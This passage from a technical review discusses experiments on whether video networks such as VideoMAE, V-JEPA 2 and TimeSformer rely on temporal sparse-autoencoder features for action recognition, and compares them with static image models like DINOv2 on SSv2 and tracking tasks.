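A feature that fails the test isn't necessarily static, either. A temporal feature can have no covariance with any of the chosen quantities, or too little to detect with 3,000 clips. For example, the researchers measure direction as an angle from −180° to 180°. Leftward motion lies at both ends of that scale, so a feature for leftward motion may have almost no covariance with the angle, although it could still pass the test for horizontal velocity. V-JEPA 2 has zero axes for direction, but probes easily read direction from the network, so it does contain the information. Steering experiments suggest that this information is spread over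 many dimensions.

The clips also contain only one kind of change, so they can't reveal a feature for growing brightness or for a hand moving left. Li and colleagues show how to extend the test to several objects, provided that the objects' starting positions are independent. If two balls shared the same random start, the distance between them could change in the same way in every clip, and a static feature for "the balls are close together" could pass the test.

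### Removing the features that passed

To test whether the temporal SAE features matter for recognising actions, Li and colleagues removed the features' directions from every token of 1,740 SSv2 clips, using the same kind of projection that Joseph and colleagues used to remove probe directions. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of other features. "Clearly static" features had an absolute t-statistic below 2 for every motion quantity, and "intermediate" features fell between these and the features that passed. The random features could include some that never responded to the ball. The table gives accuracy in percent.

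| Model | Features removed | None removed | Passed the test | Intermediate | Clearly static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

The fine-tuned VideoMAE was the only model whose accuracy fell more when the researchers removed the features that passed the test than when they removed other features. V-JEPA 2, by contrast, lost 14.1 points without the clearly static features and 10.3 without the temporal ones. For TimeSformer, the researchers used the second-to-last layer because the model's classifier uses only a summary token from the final layer.

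The researchers also tried a task that should depend more directly on motion. They chose 35 pairs of SSv2 actions that differ in a single aspect of movement, such as pushing something left or right, and had each model choose between the two. Removing the temporal features lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for VideoMAE, 1.7 for V-JEPA 2 and 1.1 for TimeSformer, compared with 0.9, 2.2 and 0.1 points for removing random features. Tripling the temporal features' activations barely changed accuracy over all the actions.

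Larger changes to single features had clearer effects. When the researchers set one feature at a time to an extreme value, four temporal features in the fine-tuned VideoMAE each switched at least half of the predictions for at least one of ten pairs of opposite actions to the other action in the pair. None of the static features, tested in equal number, did so. In V-JEPA 2, three temporal and three static features did. This test shows that a feature can influence the classifier, but gives little evidence of its role at normal strength.

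Li and colleagues take the results for the 35 pairs as considerable evidence that the models don't specially rely on temporal features for such tasks, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They changed only the last or second-to-last layer. By then, a network may already have used motion to work out the action, so removing motion features may have little effect. They also matched the groups of features by number, not by how much of the activation each group accounts for. Kim and colleagues did use a matched comparison when they removed speed directions from the input to a language model, and the effect on judging speed was large.

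The researchers suggest that the test may have missed important temporal features, that SSv2 may depend on kinds of motion a ball doesn't show, or that the SAE may have divided up the activations badly. They favour a fourth explanation, that the classifier itself combines static features from different frames.

### Motion put together by the classifier

This explanation fits Bagad and Zisserman's finding that DINOv2's frame descriptions, kept in order, were enough to tell many opposite actions apart. It fits V-JEPA 2 particularly well, because that model's classifier is an attentive probe, which can combine frames.

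In *Scaling 4D Representations*, Carreira, Gokay and colleagues (2024) ran image and video networks on 16-frame clips without changing the networks, added a learned code for time to the features, and trained a small attention module for each task. The table shows some of their results. Higher is better except for camera pose, where the figure is an error.

| Model | SSv2 actions (%) | Point tracking | Object tracking | Camera pose error |
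|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 52.2 | 36.6 | 51.7 | 2.00 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 54.8 | 39.9 | 50.6 | 1.89 |
| VideoMAE Base | 52.3 | 79.2 | 73.1 | 0.37 |
| VideoMAE Large | 62.7 | 78.3 | 74.9 | 0.28 |

On SSv2, DINOv2 Large matches VideoMAE Base, but it is more than three times as large, and a VideoMAE of equal size scores about ten points higher. Still, DINOv2's 52% accuracy over 174 actions shows that a classifier can do fairly well with static features given in order.

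The result also depends heavily on the set-up. With a four-layer attention classifier on unchanged features, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 67.4% on SSv2 for DINOv2 Giant, 70.1% for its successor DINOv3 and 73.8% for V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues also used a four-layer classifier but measured only 50.7% for DINOv2, against 75.3% for the same size of V-JEPA 2. The image model's score differs by almost 17 points between the two papers, but the video model's differs by only 1.5. In Assran and colleagues' set-up, DINOv2 still reached 93.4% on hand-gesture recognition, compared with 97.7% for V-JEPA 2.

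SSv2 accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a network's motion features matter, since a capable classifier can partly replace them. Point tracking would be a better task for the removal experiment, because Carreira and colleagues found that image models did badly on it even when the added module could combine frames. But point tracking wouldn't exclude static features entirely. On the DAVIS videos, *DINOv3* followed objects just by matching similar patches from one frame to the next, and scored 83.3 out of 100 without any training on video.
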